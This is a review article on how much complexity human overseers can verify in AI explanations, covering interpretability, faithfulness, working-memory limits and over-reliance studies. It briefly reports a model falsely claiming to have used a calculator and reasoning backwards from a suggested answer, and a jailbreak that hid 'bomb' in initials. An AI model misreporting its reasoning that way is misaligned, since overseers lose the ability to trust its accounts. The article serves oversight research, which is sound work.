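# How much complexity a human overseer can verify in an explanation

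## What does it mean to verify an explanation?

AI systems now produce a lot of work that a person must approve, such as mathematical proofs, software changes, and accounts of why a model behaved as it did. This person, the overseer, usually receives an explanation with the work and must decide whether to accept it. Verifying the explanation means checking it well enough that the overseer would probably find a real flaw. How well people can do this depends on the explanation's size and complexity.

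This question is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed several methods, including adversarial protocols and splitting hard judgements into easier ones, both of which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews. But in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using these methods in production.

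### One refusal, three checks

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this case to study how a refusal arises inside the model. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether the following explanation is true: the model detected the two chemicals, connected the pair with a toxic gas, classed the request as harmful and refused.

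Ordinary users get less than this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted models' refusals of harmful requests by the reason given. The stated reason was ethics in 70% of refusals, policy in 6% and lack of ability in 1%. The other 23% included no reason.

The easiest thing to check is whether each step follows. Bleach and ammonia do produce a toxic gas, an advertisement for mixing them would put readers at risk, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have grounds to refuse this one. Anyone with a little chemistry can confirm all of it in a minute without going near the model, which is also why it settles so little. Perhaps the model had met the words "bleach and ammonia" in so many warnings that the pair alone set off a refusal, with no link to any gas. The chemistry would be just as sound and the account would be false. (The model's willingness to advertise either chemical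 alone rules out a trigger on a single word. It doesn't rule out a trigger on the pair.)

So the overseer also needs to know whether the account matches the real system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this faithfulness and defines it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the real basis of the prediction.

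Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Some of the most direct tests come from interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers can change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

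For the bleach case, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that led the model to a particular word. Claude's refusals tend to open with "I apologize", so they traced backwards from the "I". Then they switched off important parts of the graph and recorded what the model wrote instead. This is much better evidence than sound chemistry, but it has gaps. The graph is based on a substitute model, in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret replace some of the original's components. It also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The researchers prune the graph and group its nodes by hand before they draw the final diagram. They call such graphs hypotheses about the model, and say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

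Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the overseer another kind of explanation to verify. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) held the written reasoning fixed in four open-source models and found that the final decision to refuse or comply then varied much less. In models trained to imitate a larger one, small differences in the opening sentence could determine that decision. The written reasoning therefore influences whether a model refuses, but this doesn't establish that it is faithful, because a sentence can change a decision without stating the reasons for it.

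Written reasoning can also be plainly false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23423, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. When they suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

Even a sound and faithful explanation may not cover what an overseer needs to know. The bleach explanation covers a single prompt, a request for a cleaning-product advertisement, but most overseers want to know whether the model will refuse dangerous requests in general. When the same model was given a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, it began to give instructions before refusing in the next sentence. Even a completely true explanation of the bleach refusal would not have helped an overseer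 foresee this.

The gap matters most when someone builds a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers have outlined a safety case that would rely on safeguards against a model that may be working against its developers, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated one.

### What an approval is worth

An overseer's approval of an explanation should reassure other people only if the same overseer would rarely have approved a false one.

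The detection rate is the share of flaws that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a report of a flaw where there is none. Researchers need to measure both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm. They can't measure either in ordinary work, because nobody knows which items are flawed. Instead, they plant flaws, known as seeded errors, or mix in real mistakes that they have already identified.

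Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took the latter route. They showed high-school graduates eight answers, four right and four wrong, by the model DeepSeek R1 to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were difficult enough that participants mostly could not solve them unaided, and participants earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Different groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. The table gives the results for people who saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, calculated from the published accuracy figures and scaled to 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

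| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 75 | 25 (false alarms) |
| **Answer is wrong** | 58 (missed) | 42 (detected) |

These reviewers accepted 133 answers, of which 58 (44%) were wrong. An answer had a 50% chance of being wrong before review, so a reviewer's approval lowered that chance by six percentage points. Someone who hears only that a reviewer approved the answer can't tell these reviewers from ones who catch nearly every error.

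Participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers, but they said only whether an answer was right or wrong, without pointing to the mistake. A person who rejected 42% of all answers at random would have matched that rate. The only evidence that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones is that they rejected fewer of the correct answers, 25%.

People who saw the answer with no explanation caught about 47% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 39% of the right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their results are slightly more favorable than that. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 5, and overall accuracy rose from 54% to 58%. It did not help people catch wrong answers, however. The detection rate fell from 47% to 42%, which could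 easily be chance because each figure is based on roughly a hundred wrong answers. People caught the most errors, about 53%, when the explanation argued both for and against the answer, and they raised false alarms on 32% of the right answers. The researchers chose participants who lacked the means to check the answers, so these results are a poor guide to how experts would do.

### Persuasion, understanding and verification

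People who find an explanation clear tend to trust the system behind it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), users looked at visualisations of an AI system's decisions, some with text written by a language model. The text raised their sense of understanding, and a greater sense of understanding went with higher trust. Users only rated how they felt, so the study doesn't show whether they understood more.

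*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that as a system became noisier, participants got worse at predicting what it would do, but their ratings of how predictable it was did not change. People also read more into an explanation than it contains. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which users generalised an explanation of one decision to the whole model. An overseer who reads the bleach account and concludes that the model recognises chemical hazards has made the same mistake.

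In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a related weakness: people overestimate how well they understand how things work. They named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and a later calculation from two of the original studies put the effect at about half a standard deviation.

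The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is a problem for overseers because an explanation of why a model refused describes a mechanism. Training may not help much. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field, though not everyday devices. In their own experiment, with 255 students and events from national history, an extra memory task did not directly increase the overestimate. Students who did worse on the memory task did overestimate more, but that result came from an exploratory analysis.

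It is unclear how far this carries over to reading an AI system's explanation. The original experiments concerned things people believed they already knew, and they measured self-ratings, not missed errors. *Perceived System Predictability* hypothesizes that the illusion may explain why its participants failed to notice their predictions getting worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as answers from search engines and AI become easier to get, which seems plausible.

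One practical remedy is to ask overseers to explain what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and propose that independent auditors ask staff at AI companies to explain AI-written research contributions in a meeting, without AI help. If staff could not explain a contribution, work that depends on it would stop.

Verification does not always require understanding. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests mechanically whether each step of a formally written proof follows, can establish that a proof holds even if no person understands it, provided that someone has read what the theorem states. People can also understand an explanation that is false. Anyone could understand the claim that a model used a calculator, and explain it fluently to an auditor, even if the model had not used one. Understanding makes a reviewer more likely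 to notice a flaw, but only measuring the detection rate can establish how much more likely. The proposal's requirements are also weakest for accounts of refusals, since staff would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry in general understands.

### Three kinds of complexity

An explanation can be hard to verify because of its interacting parts, its length or its new concepts.

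Interacting parts are the elements that a person must consider together because the judgement cannot be split into smaller ones. The bleach advertisement has two, the sentence about bleach and the sentence about ammonia. A reviewer who checks them separately will approve both and miss that the combination is poisonous. Two parts are easy to consider together, but a software fault that appears only when five settings combine has five, which starts to reach the limits of working memory.

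Length is the total amount to read. For example, a code change might rename one function in 3,000 places. No line is difficult and few lines need to be compared with each other, but a tired reader may miss the one place where the new name is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They write that a single contribution may consist of hundreds of separate code changes.

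New concepts are ideas that the reader has to learn before judging an explanation. A diagram of the bleach refusal could have only three boxes, one of them labelled "harmful request", and most people still could not verify it. They would need to know what a feature is, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion of one remains fuzzy. They would also need to know that a researcher chose the label after looking at examples of text that activate the feature, and that the features don't capture all of the model's activity.

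Reducing one kind of complexity often increases another. When Lindsey and colleagues group related features into a single box, the reader has fewer parts to keep track of and less to read, but must learn what the box stands for and trust that the features in it belong together.

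## How much can a person hold in mind at once?

A reviewer can handle a long explanation by spending more time on it, and a new concept by learning it. Interacting parts are harder to handle because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. The limit depends on the task. People can briefly remember about four unrelated items, but they seem able to imagine only one object moving at a time.

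### Memory and chunks

The traditional estimate that people can hold seven items in memory comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956). Miller noticed that the amount of information in each item hardly affected how many they could remember. People could repeat back about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) or about five short English words, although a word picked from a list of a thousand carries ten times as much information as a binary digit. He concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit.

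Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), lowered the estimate to about four chunks. He argued that Miller's seven was only a rough figure, and that people hold only three to five chunks when experimenters stop them from grouping or rehearsing the items.

Psychologists still disagree about how much a person can hold in mind at once. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes a dispute over whether memory has a fixed number of slots or whether each extra item makes the others less precise. If the second view is right, an overloaded reviewer would remember everything less precisely without ever reaching a clear limit.

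People seem to lose track of how items are linked before they forget the items themselves. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested people on word lists of different lengths. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by confusing one word on the list with another. They rarely chose a word that had not been on the list. A reviewer might likewise remember every assumption in an argument but attach one to the wrong step, though Oberauer's participants only had to remember words.

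Chunking is the main way around the limit. Miller says the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are too many for anyone to repeat after one hearing, but someone who has learned a one-digit name for each group of three can store them as 504716. He reports that Sidney Smith had 20 volunteers study schemes like this for five or ten minutes. They all improved, but by less than expected, apparently because translating one group made them lose part of the next. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. A reviewer who has just read a glossary is probably more like the volunteers than like Smith.

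In the classic 1973 experiment on expertise, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from the middle of a game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong club player 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that a small advantage remains. The master had learned thousands of patterns, and random positions contain few of them.

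Chunking can hide errors. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), use speed as an example. Speed is distance divided by time, which relates three quantities, but a driver can treat it as a single number on a dial. The relation between the quantities is then unavailable until the driver unpacks the chunk, for example to work out how speed changes when the distance grows and the time shrinks. An expert who treats a familiar routine as one unit can follow a much larger program than a beginner can, but will not see a fault inside the routine without unpacking it.

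### Variables that interact

Reviewing an explanation is closer to working out how four things affect each other than to remembering them. Graeme Halford's group at the University of Queensland tested this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics, such as which cakes people prefer. Each graph came with an incomplete description, which participants had to complete so that it matched the graph. All of them had experience of reading this kind of data.

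The graphs showed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Here is a three-way interaction with invented ratings out of ten:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 6 | 4 | 2 |

People prefer fresh cake to frozen, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. It is 4 points stronger if the cakes are iced but only 1 point stronger if they are not. The 3-point difference between those figures is the three-way interaction. A reader who ignores the icing and averages the two figures will get 2.5 points, which is wrong for cakes with or without icing.

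A four-way interaction adds another variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low-fat, and the reader must judge whether the 3-point difference changes with it. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports the comment "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" from the four-way problems. Participants' confidence fell along with their performance, which is mildly reassuring because overseers who know they are lost can report it.

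Halford's group chose interactions because nobody can interpret the variables in them one at a time. To control for the amount of reading, they compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that together had the same number of bars and about as much text, and they matched four-way problems with pairs of three-way ones (quoted in Raemon, 2019, *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*). The drop in performance from three-way to four-way problems is therefore hard to explain by length.

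The limit depends partly on how variables are counted. The 2005 experiment puts it at four variables, meaning a four-way interaction. Halford, Wilson and Phillips also count the outcome (here, the rating), so for them a three-way interaction relates four variables. They report asking 30 staff and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten answered two-way, 14 three-way and 6 four-way. Together, the results suggest that experienced people are fairly comfortable with three interacting factors, struggle with four and cannot follow five.

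Many problems have fewer interacting parts than they seem to, because they can be split without losing information. Halford, Wilson and Phillips give a test for this. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Anyone could rebuild these three facts from two lists, one of who played what and one of which game was played where. Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. The same two lists now imply that John played soccer at the school, which never happened. Splitting the facts by person or by place also fails, so the person, game and place in each fact have to stay together.

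People who face too many interacting parts may keep working but overlook some of the interactions. Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare them to a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors and then analyses the factors two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but the analysis will leave out the three-way interaction. This is worse for verification than an obvious breakdown, because a reviewer who has got most of it right may have no reason to doubt the rest.

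### Simulating a mechanism

To check an explanation of how something works, a reviewer often has to simulate it mentally, following how a change in one part affects the next and eventually the output. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman measured how many moving objects people can simulate, using nine experiments with 313 participants. People watched an animated ball bounce and then vanish. They had to imagine the rest of its motion and indicate when it would have hit the ground. Others did the same with two balls that bounced at different rhythms.

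With one ball, people's estimates were close to the truth, but with two, their answers changed substantially. To find out why, the researchers compared a computer model that moved both balls in parallel with a serial model that moved only one at a time. The serial model fitted people's answers better.

Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four balls, according to Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*. They tested several possible explanations for the lower limit they found. The difficulty did not come from having to make two responses, and offering money did not seem to help. It persisted when the balls passed behind something instead of vanishing, and when the physics was extremely simple. Strong cues that made the two balls look like one group, such as moving in tandem, reduced the difficulty but did not remove it. People did far better when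 both balls stayed visible until they landed.

The contrast with visible objects is large. In a typical tracking experiment, a few of six to twelve identical circles flash, all the circles move around, and the viewer must then say whether a particular circle was one that flashed. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and puts the limit at three or four objects, or fewer if the objects are fast or crowded. The limit drops to one or two when viewers must also remember which object is which. This lower limit may be the fairer comparison for an overseer, who usually needs to know which variable has changed, not just that one has.

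Imagined still pictures are slightly easier to hold in mind than moving ones. In Undark, a researcher describes experiments that tested whether imagining pictures affected what people saw afterwards. The effect disappeared once people had to imagine about three or four pictures.

People can still work out what a machine with many moving parts will do, and they seem to do it by tracing the motion one part at a time. In research from the early 1990s, the psychologist Mary Hegarty showed people diagrams of pulley systems and asked whether statements about the motion of particular parts were true. They took longer over parts further along the chain of cause and effect, and their eye movements suggested that they were following the rope from one pulley to the next rather than imagining the whole system moving at once. This works well when each part's motion follows from the one before, but it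 helps less when several parts drive each other simultaneously.

Nobody knows how far the one-ball limit applies to software or AI models. Tracing two variables through a program is quite different from watching two balls, and a programmer can write down the values at each step.

### Paper, diagrams and time

Overseers have screens, notes and usually more than a few minutes, so it is unclear whether any of these limits apply to them.

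Memory limits mostly don't apply to written explanations, because readers can look back at the page instead of remembering it. Diagrams help for the same reason, although animated ones may not. Jiang and colleagues find that animations are often no better than still images, which people can inspect repeatedly, and that viewers tend to overestimate how much they have learned from animations.

The limit on interacting variables is harder to overcome, because participants in the cake experiment failed even with the graphs in front of them. Raemon describes a similar experience with a colleague's diagram of what makes workers productive. Any small piece of it made sense, but Raemon could not explain the whole even while looking at it. A commenter on the post notes that people often plot data with many variables two at a time, which loses the more complicated relationships.

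Besides storing information, paper lets a reader work through a problem in small steps. A reader who knows the procedure can find the three-way interaction in the cake table with seven subtractions: four for the preferences, two for the increases and one for the difference between them. Each step involves only two numbers. A five-way interaction, which nobody could interpret, takes 31 subtractions but no more insight. So people can check some things that involve more than four variables, even if they can't hold all the variables in mind at once.

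The reader needs a way to split the problem without losing information. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue that people can devise one themselves only if they can already grasp how the parts relate. Otherwise, someone else has to supply the method, and the reader has to trust it. Even after doing 31 subtractions correctly, the reader may still be unable to interpret the resulting number.

A reviewer also runs out of time when they don't know which parts interact. Suppose a program has 20 settings and fails only when a particular five of them combine. There are 190 pairs of settings but 15,504 sets of five, and checking every set at one minute each would take more than six working weeks. Writing the settings down makes each check easy, but it doesn't show the reviewer which sets to check.

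### Expert work that lasts weeks

We can infer much less from these experiments about a mathematician who spends a month on a proof, or an engineer who has maintained the same program for years, because these experts form new chunks as they work. Psychologists measuring the limit on chunks choose unfamiliar material, or otherwise stop people from forming new chunks, because chunks of unknown size would spoil the measurement.

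Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe how students who treat speed as one unit can use it to understand acceleration, and can then treat acceleration as one unit to understand force. They never have to relate more than four things at a time. A limit of four therefore doesn't restrict how large a theory or program someone can eventually understand. It does suggest that they have to build that understanding in stages, and laboratory tasks that last minutes give little idea of how long those stages take.

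Such tasks also don't show whether an expert's chunks are sound. A mathematician who has relied on a lemma for three weeks probably thinks of it as a single fact. If its proof contains a mistake, familiarity could make the mistake harder to notice. Testing that would require planting errors in material experts already know well, whereas the ball and cake experiments gave people new problems and asked only for the right answer.

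## How well do people check explanations of models?

Three early studies, published in 2018 and 2019, asked people to use explanations of machine-learning models small enough to work through by hand. People could follow a short set of rules if they took their time, but they did little better than chance when they had to run a tiny neural network by hand. Seeing how a model worked sometimes made people less likely to correct its mistakes.

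### Lines, terms and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of complexity slows readers most. They wrote sets of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat or which medicines they need, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien gets dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

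Participants predicted the system's recommendation, judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. In all these tasks they took the rules as true and didn't have to find mistakes in them, whereas an overseer often would.

The table shows how much time each addition cost, among people who answered correctly.

| Addition to the explanation | Food rules | Medicine rules |
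|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 second | 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. After a correction for multiple tests, new concepts had a significant effect for both topics, lines and terms for only one topic, and repetition for neither.

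A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. In some versions the researchers named the combination and defined it on a separate line, and in others they wrote it out in full each time. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concepts had names, although the researchers had expected names to save time. One possible reason is that readers had to consult two lines instead of one. A name that someone has just seen for the first time is not yet a chunk, and every question was about a different alien, so people had little chance to learn the names. Defining terms probably helps only when the reader will use them often enough to remember them.

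None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and set no time limit. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies that pressed people for time. An overseer with a fixed number of minutes per explanation might therefore make mistakes where these participants just took longer.

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments but kept only 52 to 70 in each, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. This removed the people most likely to get confused and left samples small enough that a modest drop in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about 75 to 80% lower when people had to judge the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

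*Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a more recent experiment with 22 clinicians, had a similar result. The clinicians used a prototype AI system for diagnosing lung disease. The format of its explanations was associated with how long they took, how much mental effort they reported and how much they trusted the system, but it had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, though with so few participants only a large effect would have been detectable.

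### Running a model by hand

A more demanding test of simulatability (how well a person can predict a model's output) is to give people the whole model and ask them to run it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people this test online in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They analysed responses from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

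Each person worked through three models. The decision tree was a flow chart of comparisons. The logistic regression and the very small neural network came as worksheets with blanks to fill in, so people needed only arithmetic and perhaps a calculator. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. People could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

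| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would give 50% on each question and 25% on both. The 54% for the changed network input is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, the 60% implies that only about 20% of people ran the network correctly, compared with 54% for the decision tree.

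To compare different kinds of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to reach an answer, such as fetching a number, multiplying or comparing. Each branch of a decision tree takes three operations: fetching the input, checking whether the tree ends there, and comparing the input with a threshold. An answer five branches down takes 17 operations in total, and one ten branches down takes 32.

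People took longer as the number of operations rose, and with decision trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model. Since people consistently failed on the largest networks, the researchers tentatively suggest that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations.

This figure is hard to interpret because only the neural networks were that large. The researchers left out trees and regressions of similar size because they might have been too big to display. People may have failed because of the number of operations or because of something about neural networks, and the experiment doesn't show which. Some may not have understood the worksheets.

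Size alone could plausibly explain much of the difficulty. A person who makes one slip in every 200 operations would complete 100 without error only about 61% of the time. The problem here is the number of steps, since each step involves only a couple of numbers and the worksheet stores the results. Predicting the effect of a changed input without redoing the sums is closer to a problem of interacting parts, because the change can reach the network's output through several units at once.

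Some people spent more than half an hour on one of these networks. A current language model performs billions of operations to produce a single word, so nobody will verify one by working through every step, and people have to rely on an explanation that leaves out nearly all of them.

### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, and its simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

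Some people saw these weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, as expected. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

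The model didn't account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three bathrooms, and priced one $700,000 higher than an apartment of the same size with a single bathroom. The prediction should have been corrected downwards. Unexpectedly, people who could see the model's weights corrected it less than people who could not, even though the flaw was visible on the screen. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

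They suspected information overload, since people busy with the weights may not have looked closely at the apartment. But participants also had to predict the model's price before giving their own, so those who could see the weights may instead have anchored on a high figure they had just written down.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared, which fits either explanation. The fourth experiment tested overload more directly. It removed the step in which people predicted the model's price, and it warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

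The fourth experiment makes it unlikely that anchoring on one's own prediction explains the whole effect. It is weaker evidence for overload, because a warning that directly identifies the problem might close the gap whatever its cause. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also did worst at predicting the model's output and estimating prices. This is consistent with overload, but the researchers noticed it only after the fact.

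These experiments measured how far people adjusted a price, so they don't give a detection rate. They do suggest an easy precaution, having reviewers form their own view of the case before they see the model's workings.

### Over-reliance and the cost of checking

Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong answer over-reliance, so more over-reliance means a lower detection rate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

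*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this happens because most explanations describe how a system reached its answer, and so give people no way to check the answer. The paper's counterexample is a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if the AI also draws the path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

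Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and none of those showed clear evidence that the explanation helped people and AI together do better than either alone. In the other five, the explanation did let people check the answer, and people and AI together always did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, and what counts as checkable is partly a matter of judgement.

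Even checking a path through a maze has limits. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. And one correct path doesn't show which of three exits is nearest, because the paths to the other two might be shorter.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test whether people check more when checking takes little effort. Across five studies, 731 participants had to pick the right exit from four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

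Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no noticeable difference in mazes of 10 or 25 squares. People could solve the small mazes themselves, so the path saved them little work. Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving only the answer, since the words took much effort to follow. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

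In the most extreme version, the path changed colour where it went through a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. The result shows that people will reject an answer when they know it is wrong, but whoever adds the colour must already know where the error is.

So over-reliance is at least partly a choice about how much effort to spend on checking, and better explanations can change that choice. How much this helps an overseer depends on whether there is an easy way to check the explanation. In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. An explanation of why a model refused a request has no comparable visible sign of error. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and do not cover auditing models.

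### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Language models can explain their answers in words, which are much easier to read than a table of weights. Researchers test whether these self-explanations are informative by asking people to predict the model's answer when the question changes, a measure known as counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that a cheetah could outrun a car and explains why. Someone who understands the explanation should be better able to predict the model's answer about a sports car, whether or not its answer about the cheetah is correct.

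In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations from GPT-4, by then an old model, helped 28 people predict its next answer. People predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it, a gain of 14 correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

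The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. They helped little when the new question changed an assumption, for example by turning a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin into one about a president. On questions like this, people were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, which is worse than a coin toss. Sometimes the explanation misled people. One participant switched from a right prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

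Self-explanations do not reliably help people check whether an answer is correct, either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped. The students had passed a placement test and, much like the people with small mazes, could often solve the problems themselves.

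The layout of the reasoning may also matter. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a deliberately inserted error. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones. But they were better at noticing and locating errors in a plain sequence of steps, and they more often marked correct reasoning as wrong in the formats they preferred. The examples averaged fewer than four steps, so a plan may have had little to organise and might be more useful in an argument of 40 steps.

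### AI stand-ins for human subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models to stand in for human readers. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* gives some reason to think this could work. It describes Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, whose outputs accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than standard cognitive models did. But a model that predicts how long people take to make a choice may not predict which errors they will miss.

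The same kind of test has produced very different results for people and AI models. In Zhu and colleagues' study, reasoning that did not help students raised the accuracy of AI raters from 55.0% to 84.8%. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and those of a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for people. The rules may explain part of that gap, because the AI judges first decided whether they could infer an answer, whereas people always had to guess. Still, on the items that people also judged, the AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

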